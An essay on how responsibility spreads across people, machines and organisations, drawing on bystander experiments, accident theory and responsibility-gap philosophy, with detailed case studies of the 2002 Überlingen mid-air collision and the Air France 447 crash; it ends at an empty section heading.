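# Diffusion of responsibility between people and machines in complex systems

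## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Diffusion of responsibility is the spreading of a duty over several parties so that each feels or bears less of it. Social psychologists made the term familiar in the late 1960s through studies of people who witness an emergency. Safety researchers, sociologists and philosophers have since applied the idea to socio-technical systems, which consist of machines, the people who use and manage them, and the rules and organisations around them. One example is an airliner together with its crew, maker, airline and regulator. Another is a benefits office that relies on a computer to work out what people owe.

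The usual claim is that complex systems fail less because a part breaks than because responsibility is scattered across the points where people, machines and organisations meet. This claim grew out of two bodies of work that for a long time had little to do with each other. Sociologists and engineers studied why accidents happen in well-built systems, while political theorists and philosophers asked whom to hold responsible after a failure. Their answers sound alike and are easy to confuse, but they concern two different problems, either of which can occur without the other. In diffusion before the event, dividing a duty can help cause a harm because each party leaves the check or the action to another. In diffusion after the event, dividing a duty can leave nobody, or the wrong person, answering for a harm.

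### When nothing breaks

Suppose a clinic keeps vaccines in a refrigerator. A thermometer inside sends a text message to the night nurse and to a maintenance firm whenever the temperature passes eight degrees. If the thermometer sticks at five degrees while the vaccines warm up, that is a component failure: a part does not do what its specification requires. (Software and data count as parts too.)

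The vaccines can also spoil when every part works. The building's energy-saving timer cuts the power to the refrigerator's socket at midnight, as the building manager programmed it to, and the refrigerator warms up. The thermometer sends both messages. The nurse has instructions to leave repairs to the firm, and she can see that the firm got the message. The firm's contract requires it to come when the clinic calls, but nobody calls, and by morning the vaccines are useless. This is an interaction failure, a harm that arises from how parts work together even when each part meets its specification. It occurs at the interfaces, the points where control, information or a task passes between a person and a machine or between two organisations.

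In that story, only the unanswered message involved a divided duty, with two parties each leaving the job to the other. One careless engineer in charge of both the timer and the refrigerator could have made the same mistake with the power. Evidence that accidents come from interactions therefore doesn't by itself show that they come from scattered responsibility.

It is well established that accidents of this kind happen. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. Its landing legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent, as expected. The software engineers had understood such signals to mean that the craft had landed, so the program shut down the engines early and the lander crashed. The legs and the software both met their requirements. Leveson calls this a component interaction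 accident, because she counts a component as having failed only if it does not perform its intended function, as defined in its requirements. She concludes that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

The sociologist Charles Perrow had made a related argument in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, prompted by the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. His later encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* summarizes the argument in terms of two properties. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators don't anticipate. It is tightly coupled if it has so little slack that a failure spreads before anyone can contain it. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher. A nuclear plant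 is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that such systems will eventually have an accident, however hard people try to prevent it. He calls these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, though they may be rare.

Perrow and Leveson disagree about whether an accident needs a failure, though they are often cited for the same point. Perrow's "system accidents" start from small failures that combine. At Three Mile Island there were four, three of which had happened before, and the staff could have handled any one of them on its own. Leveson's interaction accidents may involve no failure.

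### How a duty thins out

The best-known evidence that people do less when others share a duty comes from *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), a laboratory study at New York University. The experimenters recruited 72 students, 59 of them women, for what they said was a discussion of personal problems at college. Each student sat alone in a small room with headphones and a microphone. The other voices were recordings. Only one microphone was live at a time, so a student could not find out what anyone else was doing. One speaker mentioned, with embarrassment, that he was prone to seizures. On his second turn he seemed to have one, begged for help, choked and went quiet. The experimenters timed how long the student took to leave the room and report it, and stopped waiting after six minutes.

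What they varied was the number of other people the student believed were listening. For the women in the main comparison, the results were these:

| Listeners, including the student | Students | Reported before the voice cut out | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Every student who thought she was the only listener eventually reported the seizure, but 38% of those in the largest group never did. Darley and Latané had predicted this difference for three reasons: the responsibility to help spreads over everyone present, so does any blame for not helping, and each listener can tell herself that somebody else is already acting. Indifference did not explain the failure to report, since many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim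 was all right.

If each of *n* listeners helps with probability *P*, and they decide independently, the victim's chance of getting help from at least one is 1 − (1 − *P*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With the percentages above, that comes to about 85% for one listener, 86% for two and 84% for five. By the time his voice cut out, then, the victim would have been about as likely to get help from five hesitant listeners as from one. But help from the larger group would have come later. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds into the seizure, a single listener would have helped in about half the cases, and a group of five in none. For a pilot or a driver, a delay of half a minute can be disastrous. In an office procedure that runs for years, such hesitation would not by itself explain why nobody ever speaks up.

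The students also had no assigned job, unlike a controller or a claims reviewer, and no machine took part, though later experiments put one in the bystander's place. The research was inspired by newspaper reports that 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York and done nothing. Those reports were inaccurate, but the textbook chapter *Bystander apathy* notes that the psychologists who publicised the correction in 2007 still found the experiments persuasive.

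Inside organisations, where people do have assigned jobs, the evidence is mostly anecdotal, but *Engineering a Safer World* gives two good examples. At an iron and steel plant, a signal that told transport workers the state of the blast furnace stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments each waited for the other to fix it. The United States lost a Milstar satellite because of a typing error in the data loaded into its launch rocket. Each group involved in testing had assumed that another group was running the software with the actual data, and none was. Leveson also cites the psychologist Jacques Leplat's idea that accidents cluster where two controllers share a process or where the areas they control meet. In a steel industry study she reports from his work, 67% of incidents with material damage happened in areas where groups worked side by side, although these were only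 a small share of all work areas. This is one study of one industry, reported second-hand, and such areas may be dangerous for reasons other than unclear duties.

Her longest example shows the effects of divided duties both before and after a harm. On 15 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in clear weather over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. An officer on a radar aircraft thought she had to track aircraft only south of the 36th parallel, while the controller for the north thought she was tracking them there too. The investigation identified 130 factors in the shootdown, but the military court-martialled only one person, the senior director on the radar aircraft, and the court acquitted him.

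### Who answers afterwards

"Responsible" has at least five meanings, and the case of the spoiled vaccines shows how they differ. The building manager who set the timer is causally responsible, since the vaccines would have kept without that setting. The duties of a role are what a job or contract obliges someone to do before anything goes wrong, such as the firm's duty to come when called. Moral blame usually requires that a person could have known better and acted otherwise, so a manager who had never heard of the refrigerator may deserve none. Legal liability is any burden the law imposes, and it can fall on a clinic that did nothing blameworthy. Accountability means having to explain the outcome, pay for it or face a penalty. An accountability gap exists when, in practice, nobody has to do any of these.

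Political theorists wrote about this problem before AI researchers did. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Dennis Thompson (1980) called it the problem of many hands, because so many officials contribute to a decision that it becomes hard to hold any one of them responsible. The usual solutions were to blame the person at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility. He proposed asking of each official separately whether they helped cause the outcome and did so willingly.

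He later conceded that this has limits. In Thompson (2014), *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, he grants that after a great disaster the faults of individuals, even added together, may amount to less than the harm. He proposes appointing particular people to oversee the organisation's design, so that someone can be held to account next time. "Ironically, it requires creating more hands", he writes, but with more exactly defined duties. He also criticises inquiries that avoid naming individuals. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 declined to assign individual blame and settled on findings such as a "failure of imagination". Thompson objects on the practical ground that nobody can redesign a job without knowing who decided what in it.

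Some philosophers thought that machines that learn made matters worse. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued, roughly, that a manufacturer or operator is responsible for what a machine does because he can know, and so control, how it will behave. But a machine that learns after it leaves the factory, he argued, can behave in ways that neither can predict, even in principle. He concluded that neither can fairly be held responsible for what it does, and that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or live with a responsibility gap. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible, because none had enough control or knowledge.

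Daniel Tigard replied in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that moral responsibility is a flexible set of practices that still applies when one condition is missing. People can demand reasons, take on duties for the future and change how they use a tool, even if no one foresaw what it did. The disagreement is partly about what responsibility means, since Matthias has in mind fair blame for a past act and Tigard something wider. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the supposed gap into four (in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility), and on their account one gap may exist where another does not.

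Still, Matthias seems to move too quickly from "could not predict" to "not responsible". In his 2014 article, Thompson answers a similar excuse in human organisations. An executive can be responsible without having foreseen exactly which subordinate would skip which procedure, because skipped procedures are a familiar fault that a competent person takes precautions against. Someone who puts a learning system to work usually knows that it will make mistakes of a known kind. If so, their decision to rely on an output without checking it may be blameworthy even if they could not have foreseen that particular output.

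Divided responsibility can also end with too much blame on one person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system over which he or she had little control. The name comes from the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, the operator absorbs the damage and the technology's reputation survives. Her cases include the crash of Air France flight 447 and the meltdown at Three Mile Island. Within two weeks of the meltdown, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed it mainly to human error. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tanks, so the operators had to infer it from a reading that was wrong. They shut off pumps that would have cooled the core, and Elish does not claim they were blameless.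 She argues that they acted on what the control room showed them, while the headlines did not mention the people who had designed the room or the managers who had put off repairs.

Perrow offers a motive for blaming operators. *Accidents, Normal* explains that if the operators are at fault, the company needs only new operators or better training, and can leave the plant as it is. Companies also blame one another. An article on his book, also called *Normal Accidents*, recounts how an accident involving a Texaco oil rig and a Diamond Crystal salt mine emptied Lake Peigneur in Louisiana in seven hours without killing anyone. Neither company had understood how the rig, lake and mine affected one another, and each blamed the other afterwards.

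### The claim reaches AI

In July 2026 Kroll, Smart and colleagues brought these strands together and applied them to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. AUC is a common score for how well a model sorts cases, and the title plays on Ralph Nader's 1965 book about dangerous cars. They argue that developers mostly treat safety as a property of the model. Benchmark scores, filters and adversarial testing all concern the model, which is one component of a system, and a component that passes every test can still do harm in use. For example, American health providers used a model to pick out patients for extra care, and it used past medical costs to measure how ill people were. Black patients spend far less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had worried about bias.

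They also describe how organisations hand difficult decisions to whoever is nearest the machine. A hospital introduces a chatbot and makes a nurse its "human in the loop". If the chatbot recommends a medicine that the patient must not take, the hospital blames the nurse for not catching it. Human oversight is an arrangement in which a person is meant to watch, approve or overrule a machine's decisions. In cases like this, it mainly gives the organisation someone to blame. Kroll and colleagues think developers also escape blame, because so many contribute that no one's share stands out.

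This argument relies on selected disasters, and no such selection, however careful, can show how often systems fail in the way described. Perrow recognized that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident blame them, but nobody visits the plants that had both and ran without trouble.

### Reasons to doubt it

As a statement about frequency, the claim is probably false. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow calls component failure accidents "vastly more frequent" than system accidents. He adds that the disasters involving the space shuttle Challenger, the Bhopal chemical plant and Chernobyl were not true system accidents, because people made large and avoidable mistakes in each. Kroll and colleagues, however, use Chernobyl as their main example of a disaster in which the components worked. A more modest claim is still tenable, that a broken part may start most accidents but the organisation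 around it may affect how many become disasters. Perrow attributes the failure to prevent avoidable accidents to pressure to produce, investigators with a stake in the findings, and firms that pass their risks on to the public.

An accident may also involve both a broken part and a divided duty. The satellite was lost because a data file contained an error, which is clearly a component failure, and because the testers each relied on the others. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. *Engineering a Safer World* treats the accident as a case of separate decisions that were each reasonable on the information available. But the crewman whose job was to close the doors was asleep in his cabin, and this became fatal because the officer who normally checked had left the deck early and the captain had no indicator light to show whether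 the doors were closed. The accident therefore fits both descriptions. The distinction also depends on what counts as a part. The German research group RVS notes in *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* that the interface between two parts can be counted as a part itself, in which case many interaction failures become failures of a component called "interface". The distinction is meaningful only if there is a specification to check each part against.

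Sharing a duty is not always dangerous. At Three Mile Island, someone who arrived two hours into the accident understood what was happening and kept the rest of the core from melting. A rule making one person solely responsible would have prevented that second look. Kroll and colleagues report, from research on organisations with very good safety records, that these organisations spread safety duties widely, let some of them overlap so that people check one another, and make it clear who decides. Thompson recommends much the same with his "additional hands". The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work Perrow cites, thinks backups may do more harm than good. On present evidence, the danger seems to come less from the number of people than from overlap where each party believes the other has the final word.

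Kroll and colleagues raise the deepest objection from within the literature. They maintain that the risks behind many famous disasters were well known beforehand, and that people did not act on them for economic and political reasons. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a test showing that rising interest rates would hurt the bank, and responded by changing the assumptions in its model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later, but not because people were waiting for someone else to notice the risk. Challenger is a more mixed case, because knowledge of the faulty seals was spread over several teams, but a few engineers gave repeated warnings and did not prevail. If a person with authority knew of a danger and went ahead, "diffusion of responsibility" understates that person's responsibility.

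### Four questions for any case

An account of an accident can make almost anything look like diffusion if it lists enough participants. Four questions make that harder.

1. Did any component depart from its specification? A clear yes does not refute the claim, but it does mean that a divided duty has to explain something further, such as why nobody caught the fault. With a model that has learned from examples there may be no written specification to compare it with, and then the answer has to say so.
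2. Who held the duty, the control and the information at the decisive moment? If one person had all three, responsibility was not diffuse, whatever the organisation chart looked like. An operator who had the duty without the control or the information is a candidate for the moral crumple zone.
3. Did divided responsibility help cause the harm, or only obstruct accountability afterwards? It helped cause the harm if some party left a check or an action to another and that check or action would probably have prevented it. Companies that blame each other in court have not shown this.
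4. Who answered for it? Explaining, compensating and being punished count separately here, because different people may do each of them, and sometimes nobody does.

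## The mid-air collision over Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, two jets collided at 34,890 feet near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. One was a Tupolev Tu-154M operated by the Russian carrier Bashkirian Airlines, flying from Moscow to Barcelona with nine crew and 60 passengers, most of them children going on holiday. The other was a Boeing 757 carrying cargo for DHL from Bergamo to Brussels, with two pilots aboard. All 71 people died. Germany had delegated control of that part of its airspace to Skyguide, a Swiss company with a control centre in Zurich.

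The main source on the accident is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German bureau that investigates air accidents. The report found no technical defect on either aircraft that could have contributed. Both aircraft had a working collision warning system, and the controller in Zurich noticed the danger 43 seconds before the collision. The Tupolev's crew then received opposite instructions from the controller and the warning system. They followed the controller, while the Boeing's crew followed their warning system, so both aircraft descended.

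### How TCAS coordinates two aircraft

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) is a computer that works without ground equipment. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. The delay of the reply gives the distance, and a directional antenna gives the bearing. Every second, TCAS recalculates how long it will take the two aircraft to reach their closest point. At cruising height, a recorded voice calls "traffic, traffic" when less than 48 seconds remain, so the crew can look out and get ready. At 35 seconds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, a command to climb or descend. The two jets over Überlingen were closing at about 710 knots, or one nautical mile every five seconds, so the advisory came when they were about seven nautical miles apart.

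The computers on the two aircraft exchange data so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend", and they choose the instructions so that the flight paths don't cross. The Boeing was only about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev, but that was enough for its crew to get "descend". After an instruction, a pilot has five seconds to switch off the autopilot and start the manoeuvre by hand.

This arrangement protects both aircraft only if neither crew does the opposite of its advisory. In 2002, TCAS did not transmit its advisories to the ground, so the controller could learn of one only if a pilot reported it by radio.

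### The last minute

The Tupolev's crew saw the Boeing on their TCAS display more than two minutes before the collision and discussed it. An instructor in the right-hand seat was in command, and a copilot with no assigned duties sat behind the pilots. In the Boeing, the copilot had just left his seat to go to the lavatory. The BFU reconstructed what followed from the flight recorders, the radio recordings and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

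| Seconds left | Tupolev | Boeing | Controller in Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | |
| 43 | Commander orders a descent before the controller has finished speaking | | Begins an eight-second call: descend to 35,000 feet, expedite, crossing traffic |
| 36 | Pilot pushes the nose down; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend"; captain starts down within about two seconds | Finishes the call |
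| 33 | Copilot: "It says: climb"; commander: "He is guiding us down" | | |
| 29 | Commander acknowledges the repeated order | | Repeats the order to descend |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" | |
| 20 | Commander searches the sky to the right | | Reports the other aircraft on the right, when it is on the left |
| 13 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" | Does not hear it, because another aircraft is calling |
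| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb"; copilot: "It says: climb!" | | |
| 2 | | Copilot: "descend hard" | |

Six seconds after the advisory to climb, the Tupolev's pilot briefly pulled the control column back. He may have been reacting to TCAS, but the BFU thinks he was only steadying the descent. The controller's second call then cut short the crew's discussion. When the controller saw on his screen that the Tupolev had started to descend, he considered the problem solved and turned to another aircraft. His radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds and did not show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision.

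Either TCAS or the controller's order would probably have prevented the collision by itself. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, ran simulations in which both crews followed TCAS accurately, and the aircraft passed at a safe vertical distance. BFU also concluded that the controller's order, though late, would have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of impact, so a Boeing that had stayed level would have passed over it.

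TCAS could in principle have prevented the collision by reversing its advisories. Version 7, which both aircraft carried, allowed a reversal if at least nine seconds had passed since the first advisory and at least four remained. But it also required that the aircraft already be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft were descending at almost the same height, so TCAS did not reverse its advisories. The system worked as designed, but engineers knew about this gap in the design and had developed a modification to address it before the accident. In Eurocontrol's simulation, the modification produced a reversal that would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's pilots had followed it.

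### Which order to obey

Airline pilots today are expected to follow TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew had no such clear rule. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, had published procedures that described the advisories as "intended to assist pilots" and left commanders "full authority" to decide what to do. ICAO's warning against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory was in a separate annex, made up mostly of telecommunications specifications. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control, but also required pilots to follow an advisory without delay.

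The airline's own manual was also unclear. One passage ranked the controller's instructions among the most important means of avoiding a collision and described TCAS as an additional instrument. Another prohibited any manoeuvre against a TCAS advisory. The crew broke that prohibition, and BFU counts this among the immediate causes of the accident. But neither the manual nor ICAO's documents specified what to do when a controller and an advisory contradicted each other.

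A group of European regulators had written down the answer in 1998, in a leaflet for airlines: the pilot should follow the advisory. The leaflet had no legal force for these two crews, since neither Russia nor Bahrain, where the Boeing's operator was based, belonged to the group. Russian rules even required a pilot who saw traffic on the left at the same height to descend, which is where the Boeing was. (BFU considered rules of right of way irrelevant here, because nobody could judge the other aircraft's path by eye at night.)

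Neither crew had practised responding to a TCAS advisory that conflicted with a controller's order. The Tupolev's pilots had passed a course on TCAS but had never used it in a simulator, and according to the airline they had never met a TCAS incident in flight. The Boeing's pilots had trained with TCAS in a simulator, but without such a conflict. BFU gives three possible reasons why the Tupolev's commander followed the controller: he trusted controllers, he doubted that TCAS entitled him to disobey one, or he did not know that the other aircraft would normally receive the opposite advisory. BFU assumes that he would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

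Kroll and colleagues mention a famous mid-air collision, evidently this one, as an example of how unclear rules about automated guidance blur the responsibility for avoiding harm. Under ICAO's rules, once an aircraft left its assigned height to follow an advisory, the controller was no longer responsible for keeping it apart from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. The Boeing did so more than half a minute before the collision, which formally ended part of the controller's duty. He had no way of knowing this, and a few seconds later he repeated his order to the Tupolev. His conversation with the Tupolev had kept the frequency busy, and the Boeing's pilots reported their descent as soon as it was free.

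### The control centre

The Zurich centre had once put three controllers on the night shift, so that two could work while one rested. When traffic was light, the third would take a long break. Staff shortages later reduced the shift to two, but controllers kept taking the long break, so one person worked alone for much of the night. Skyguide's managers had known about this for years and tolerated it.

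On 1 July, about 20 minutes before the collision, the second controller went to rest in a lounge out of calling distance. Peter Nielsen, a Danish controller with a good reputation among his colleagues, stayed behind with an assistant who was not qualified to direct aircraft. Technicians had meanwhile begun to change how the computers divided up the airspace. For this work they put the radar into a reduced mode, which removed the visual conflict alert from Nielsen's screens. The alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. Nielsen did not know it was missing, and nothing on the screen indicated this. The technicians also switched off the main telephone system, with his consent.

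Then a delayed Airbus arrived for Friedrichshafen, a small airport nearby. Nielsen had to guide it from a second workstation, with its own radio frequency and a map at a different scale, and he rolled his chair back and forth between the two. He also had to announce the Airbus to the airport by telephone, but the backup telephone system had a fault, and he tried seven times without getting through. He ordered the descent a minute too late to keep the Tupolev and the Boeing properly separated.

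Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, received a conflict alert more than two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to reach Zurich on the direct line, which was out of service for most of that time. Their rules did not allow them to intervene outside their area without consulting the responsible controller. The main telephone system became available again 55 seconds before the collision, but nobody told Nielsen. He did not answer the calls that then came in, probably because he thought the system was still off.

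The BFU found that nobody had taken full responsibility for several duties that evening. Skyguide's manual required Zurich to warn neighbouring centres before switching off the telephones, but it didn't assign the task to anyone, and nobody did it. The supervisor who went home at nine (by the investigators' clock) considered the system manager responsible for explaining the technical work. The system manager briefed the controllers but didn't mention what they would lose in the reduced radar mode. Skyguide had a department for assessing such risks, but nobody told it about the work.

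A system manager and a technical expert were also in the room and might have helped. The expert stayed close to Nielsen's desk, but nobody had told Nielsen why the two were there, and they assumed that they were not responsible for his working conditions. Unlike the students in Darley and Latané's experiment, who heard someone in distress and hesitated, they did not realise that anyone was in difficulty. Dividing the work had affected what they paid attention to, before there was any question of who should act.

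### A warning from Japan, and the new rules

Much the same thing had happened in Japan on 31 January 2001. A trainee controller meant to tell a Japan Airlines DC-10 to descend, but confused the flight numbers and gave the order to a Boeing 747 of the same airline. TCAS then issued "climb" to the 747 and "descend" to the DC-10. The 747's captain followed the controller, the DC-10's crew followed TCAS, and both aircraft descended towards each other with 677 people aboard. At the last moment the 747's captain saw the other aircraft and dived beneath it. They missed each other by roughly 135 metres, and about 100 people in the 747 were hurt.

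The Japanese investigators recommended that ICAO make clear that pilots should follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction. But they published their report on 12 July 2002, almost a year and a half after the incident and eleven days after the collision over Überlingen. Investigators usually take that long to establish what happened, but in this case it was known early that one crew had followed the controller and the other TCAS, which was the central fact. Aviation had no procedure for turning such a fact into a worldwide rule before the inquiry ended.

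In October 2002, the BFU also asked ICAO to require pilots to obey TCAS regardless of what a controller ordered. ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003. Pilots now have to follow a TCAS advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory.

The software took longer to change. Version 7.1 of TCAS, standardised in 2008, can detect that two aircraft are still converging because one crew is not following its advisory, and can reverse the commands even when the aircraft are at nearly the same height. It also replaced "adjust vertical speed, adjust", which some pilots had misunderstood, with "level off, level off". The European Union gave airlines until December 2015, more than 13 years after the accident, to install it in existing aircraft. Airbus also offers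 an autopilot that can fly the TCAS manoeuvre itself.

The BFU also recommended that Zurich keep at least two controllers on active duty at all times, and that ICAO develop a way to send TCAS advisories to the ground automatically. Nielsen would then have known about the advisories the crews were receiving.

### The aftermath

In the first days after the accident, Skyguide blamed the Tupolev's crew. It later accepted responsibility and asked the victims' families for forgiveness. After the investigators published their findings in May 2004, it also accepted the criticism of its controller training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

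By then Nielsen was dead. On 24 February 2004, Vitaly Kaloyev, a Russian architect who had lost his wife and both children in the collision, went to Nielsen's home near Zurich and stabbed him to death. A Swiss court sentenced Kaloyev to eight years in prison, but courts later shortened the sentence, and he went free in November 2007.

Swiss prosecutors charged eight Skyguide employees with negligent homicide. In September 2007 the district court in Bülach convicted four managers and acquitted the other four employees. Three of the managers received suspended prison sentences and one received a fine. In Japan, by contrast, the courts convicted the trainee controller and the colleague supervising the trainee, and the Supreme Court upheld their suspended sentences in 2010.

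Bashkirian Airlines sued Germany for the loss of its aircraft, and in July 2006 a regional court in Konstanz found the German state liable. Air traffic control is a task of the state under German law, and the court held that Germany had never validly transferred it to Skyguide. The German and Swiss air traffic services had arranged the transfer between themselves in letters of agreement. Because the transfer was invalid, the court held Germany responsible for Skyguide's mistakes, even though Germany had tried to hand over the duty. The government appealed, and the parties settled in 2013 before the higher court had ruled, so the judgment never became a firm precedent.

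### The four questions

The backup telephone did not work as specified, and it took up attention that Nielsen needed for the radar. Technicians had deliberately taken the main telephone system and the visual conflict alert out of use, so these had not failed. An audible alert sounded in the control room 32 seconds before the collision, and although nobody heard it, later checks found no malfunction. TCAS met its specification on both aircraft. The accident was therefore chiefly an interaction failure, and a better telephone would have removed only one of the conditions for it.

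No one person held the duty, the control and the information at the decisive moment. Until the Boeing followed its TCAS advisory, Nielsen had the duty of keeping the aircraft apart, but he could direct them only by voice and did not know about the advisories. The Tupolev's commander controlled one aircraft and had heard both Nielsen's order and his own TCAS advisory, but he did not know what the other crew was doing. The Boeing's captain was on the same frequency and could have heard Nielsen order the Tupolev down. However, his own advisory came in the last second of that call, while he was alone at the controls, and he probably never connected the two.

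Divided responsibility helped cause the collision, and few accidents support that claim as well. The Tupolev's commander left the decision to the controller, and the controller left the rest to the crews once he saw the Tupolev descending. A clear order of priority would probably have prevented the collision, though the crew did disregard a prohibition that was already in their manual. But the night shift's staffing was a decision, however many people shared it, because those with the authority to change it knew about it and left it as it was. Swiss authorities had questioned the use of single controllers in the daytime after two near misses, and Skyguide had answered that the practice was common elsewhere. Nielsen had let two aircraft get too close in May 2001 while working without a second controller.

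Skyguide apologised, four of its managers received criminal sentences, and a court held Germany liable for the lost aircraft, so there was no general accountability gap. Nielsen was close to being a moral crumple zone, but only to the man who killed him, since the investigators and the Swiss court both looked beyond him to the organisation. However, the defendants in Bülach all worked for Skyguide, and the trial did not extend to those who had written the contradictory international rules.

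## Air France flight 447, from the crash in 2009 to the convictions of 2026

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 216 passengers and 12 crew. Early on 1 June the aircraft, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic, killing everyone aboard. The accident began when ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, an equipment failure of a kind that did not start the collision over Überlingen. The autopilot disconnected, and the speed readings were wrong for at most about a minute. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, with both engines running normally.

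Searchers found the wreck in April 2011, at a depth of 3,900 metres, and recovered the flight recorders a month later. The fullest account is the *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents. Like its German counterpart, the BEA looks for causes without assigning blame. The French criminal courts had to decide who was to blame, and they issued contradictory rulings in a process that lasted until 2026.

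### From the ice to the sea

An airliner measures its speed with Pitot probes, small tubes that face into the airflow. The difference between the pressure in the tube and the pressure of the surrounding air gives the speed. The A330 has three heated probes, each supplying its own speed measurement. High in a storm cloud, ice crystals can enter a probe faster than the heater can melt them. The pressure reading then drops, and so does the calculated speed. The probe usually clears by itself within a minute or two.

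The pilot of an A330 steers with a sidestick, which sends signals to computers that calculate how far to move each control surface. Engineers call the rules for this calculation "control laws". Under "normal law", the computers prevent the aircraft from stalling, even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. In a stall, the angle at which air meets the wings, called the angle of attack, is so steep that the wings lose much of their lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. When the measured speeds drop suddenly or disagree too much, the computers switch to "alternate law", which has no such protection and relies on a spoken warning.

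The captain had gone to rest about eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The one flying was 32 and had 807 hours on this type of aircraft, and the other was 37 and had 4,479. When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft began to roll to the right. The younger copilot took over and corrected the roll with large movements of the stick, but he also pulled it back. The nose rose to 11 degrees in ten seconds, and the aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet a minute, which an airliner at that height can do only by losing speed.

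Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the older copilot said they had lost the speed readings. He noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to go down. The younger copilot lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb. After 46 seconds, a synthetic voice began to repeat "stall, stall". The younger copilot set full thrust and kept raising the nose. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and started to fall. The warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it.

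The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection. Within seconds the stall warning stopped, although the stall had become much deeper. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose up, and air was meeting the wings at more than 40 degrees. The warning stopped because the system was designed to reject readings from the angle-of-attack sensors whenever all three measured speeds were below 60 knots. The sensors need enough airflow to give a valid reading, and the rule was meant to prevent false alarms. Lowering the nose, which was the correct action, brought the measured speed back above 60 knots and restarted the warning. On at least two occasions the younger copilot responded by pulling back, which was the wrong action but silenced the warning.

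The BEA thought it was doubtless too late to save the aircraft when the captain returned. If so, this feature of the warning badly confused the crew but probably did not determine the outcome.

### What the sensors explain

Without the ice, the autopilot would have stayed on and the flight would probably have been uneventful. But the sensor failure does not explain why the aircraft climbed until it stalled. In alternate law, an A330 stays practically level if the pilot neither pushes nor pulls on the sidestick, and only the roll needs regular correction. The engine thrust was slightly too low to maintain the aircraft's speed for long, so someone would have had to increase it. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise, and none of the known cases had involved a serious departure from the flight path.

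The speed on the left-hand display was correct again after 29 seconds, about 15 seconds before the long stall warning began. The speed on the younger copilot's display stayed wrong for longer, partly because his colleague, trying to help, had switched that display to another source just as the original one was about to recover.

The blocked probes made the altitude on the right-hand display drop by about 330 feet, so the younger copilot may have first pulled back on the stick to regain height that he had not lost. The BEA found his first reaction fairly easy to understand, given his surprise, but could offer only hypotheses about why he kept pulling.

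The cockpit made it harder for the crew to work out what was wrong. The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but no message on the screen reported this. The messages listed the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change to alternate law. One gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could make a pilot fear that he was flying too fast. The younger copilot later said something like he had the impression of too much speed, and he tried to extend the speedbrakes.

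The flight director may also have misled the younger copilot. It displays a pair of green bars on the main screen that show the pilot where to steer. The bars disappeared when the airspeed readings became invalid, then reappeared several times on their own. Shortly before the long stall warning, they came back set for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. The BEA considers it likely that he tried to follow them. Neither copilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, which tells pilots to switch the flight director off.

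The ice explains why the crew had to take over, and the displays explain part of their confusion, but neither fully accounts for the climb.

### Bainbridge's ironies

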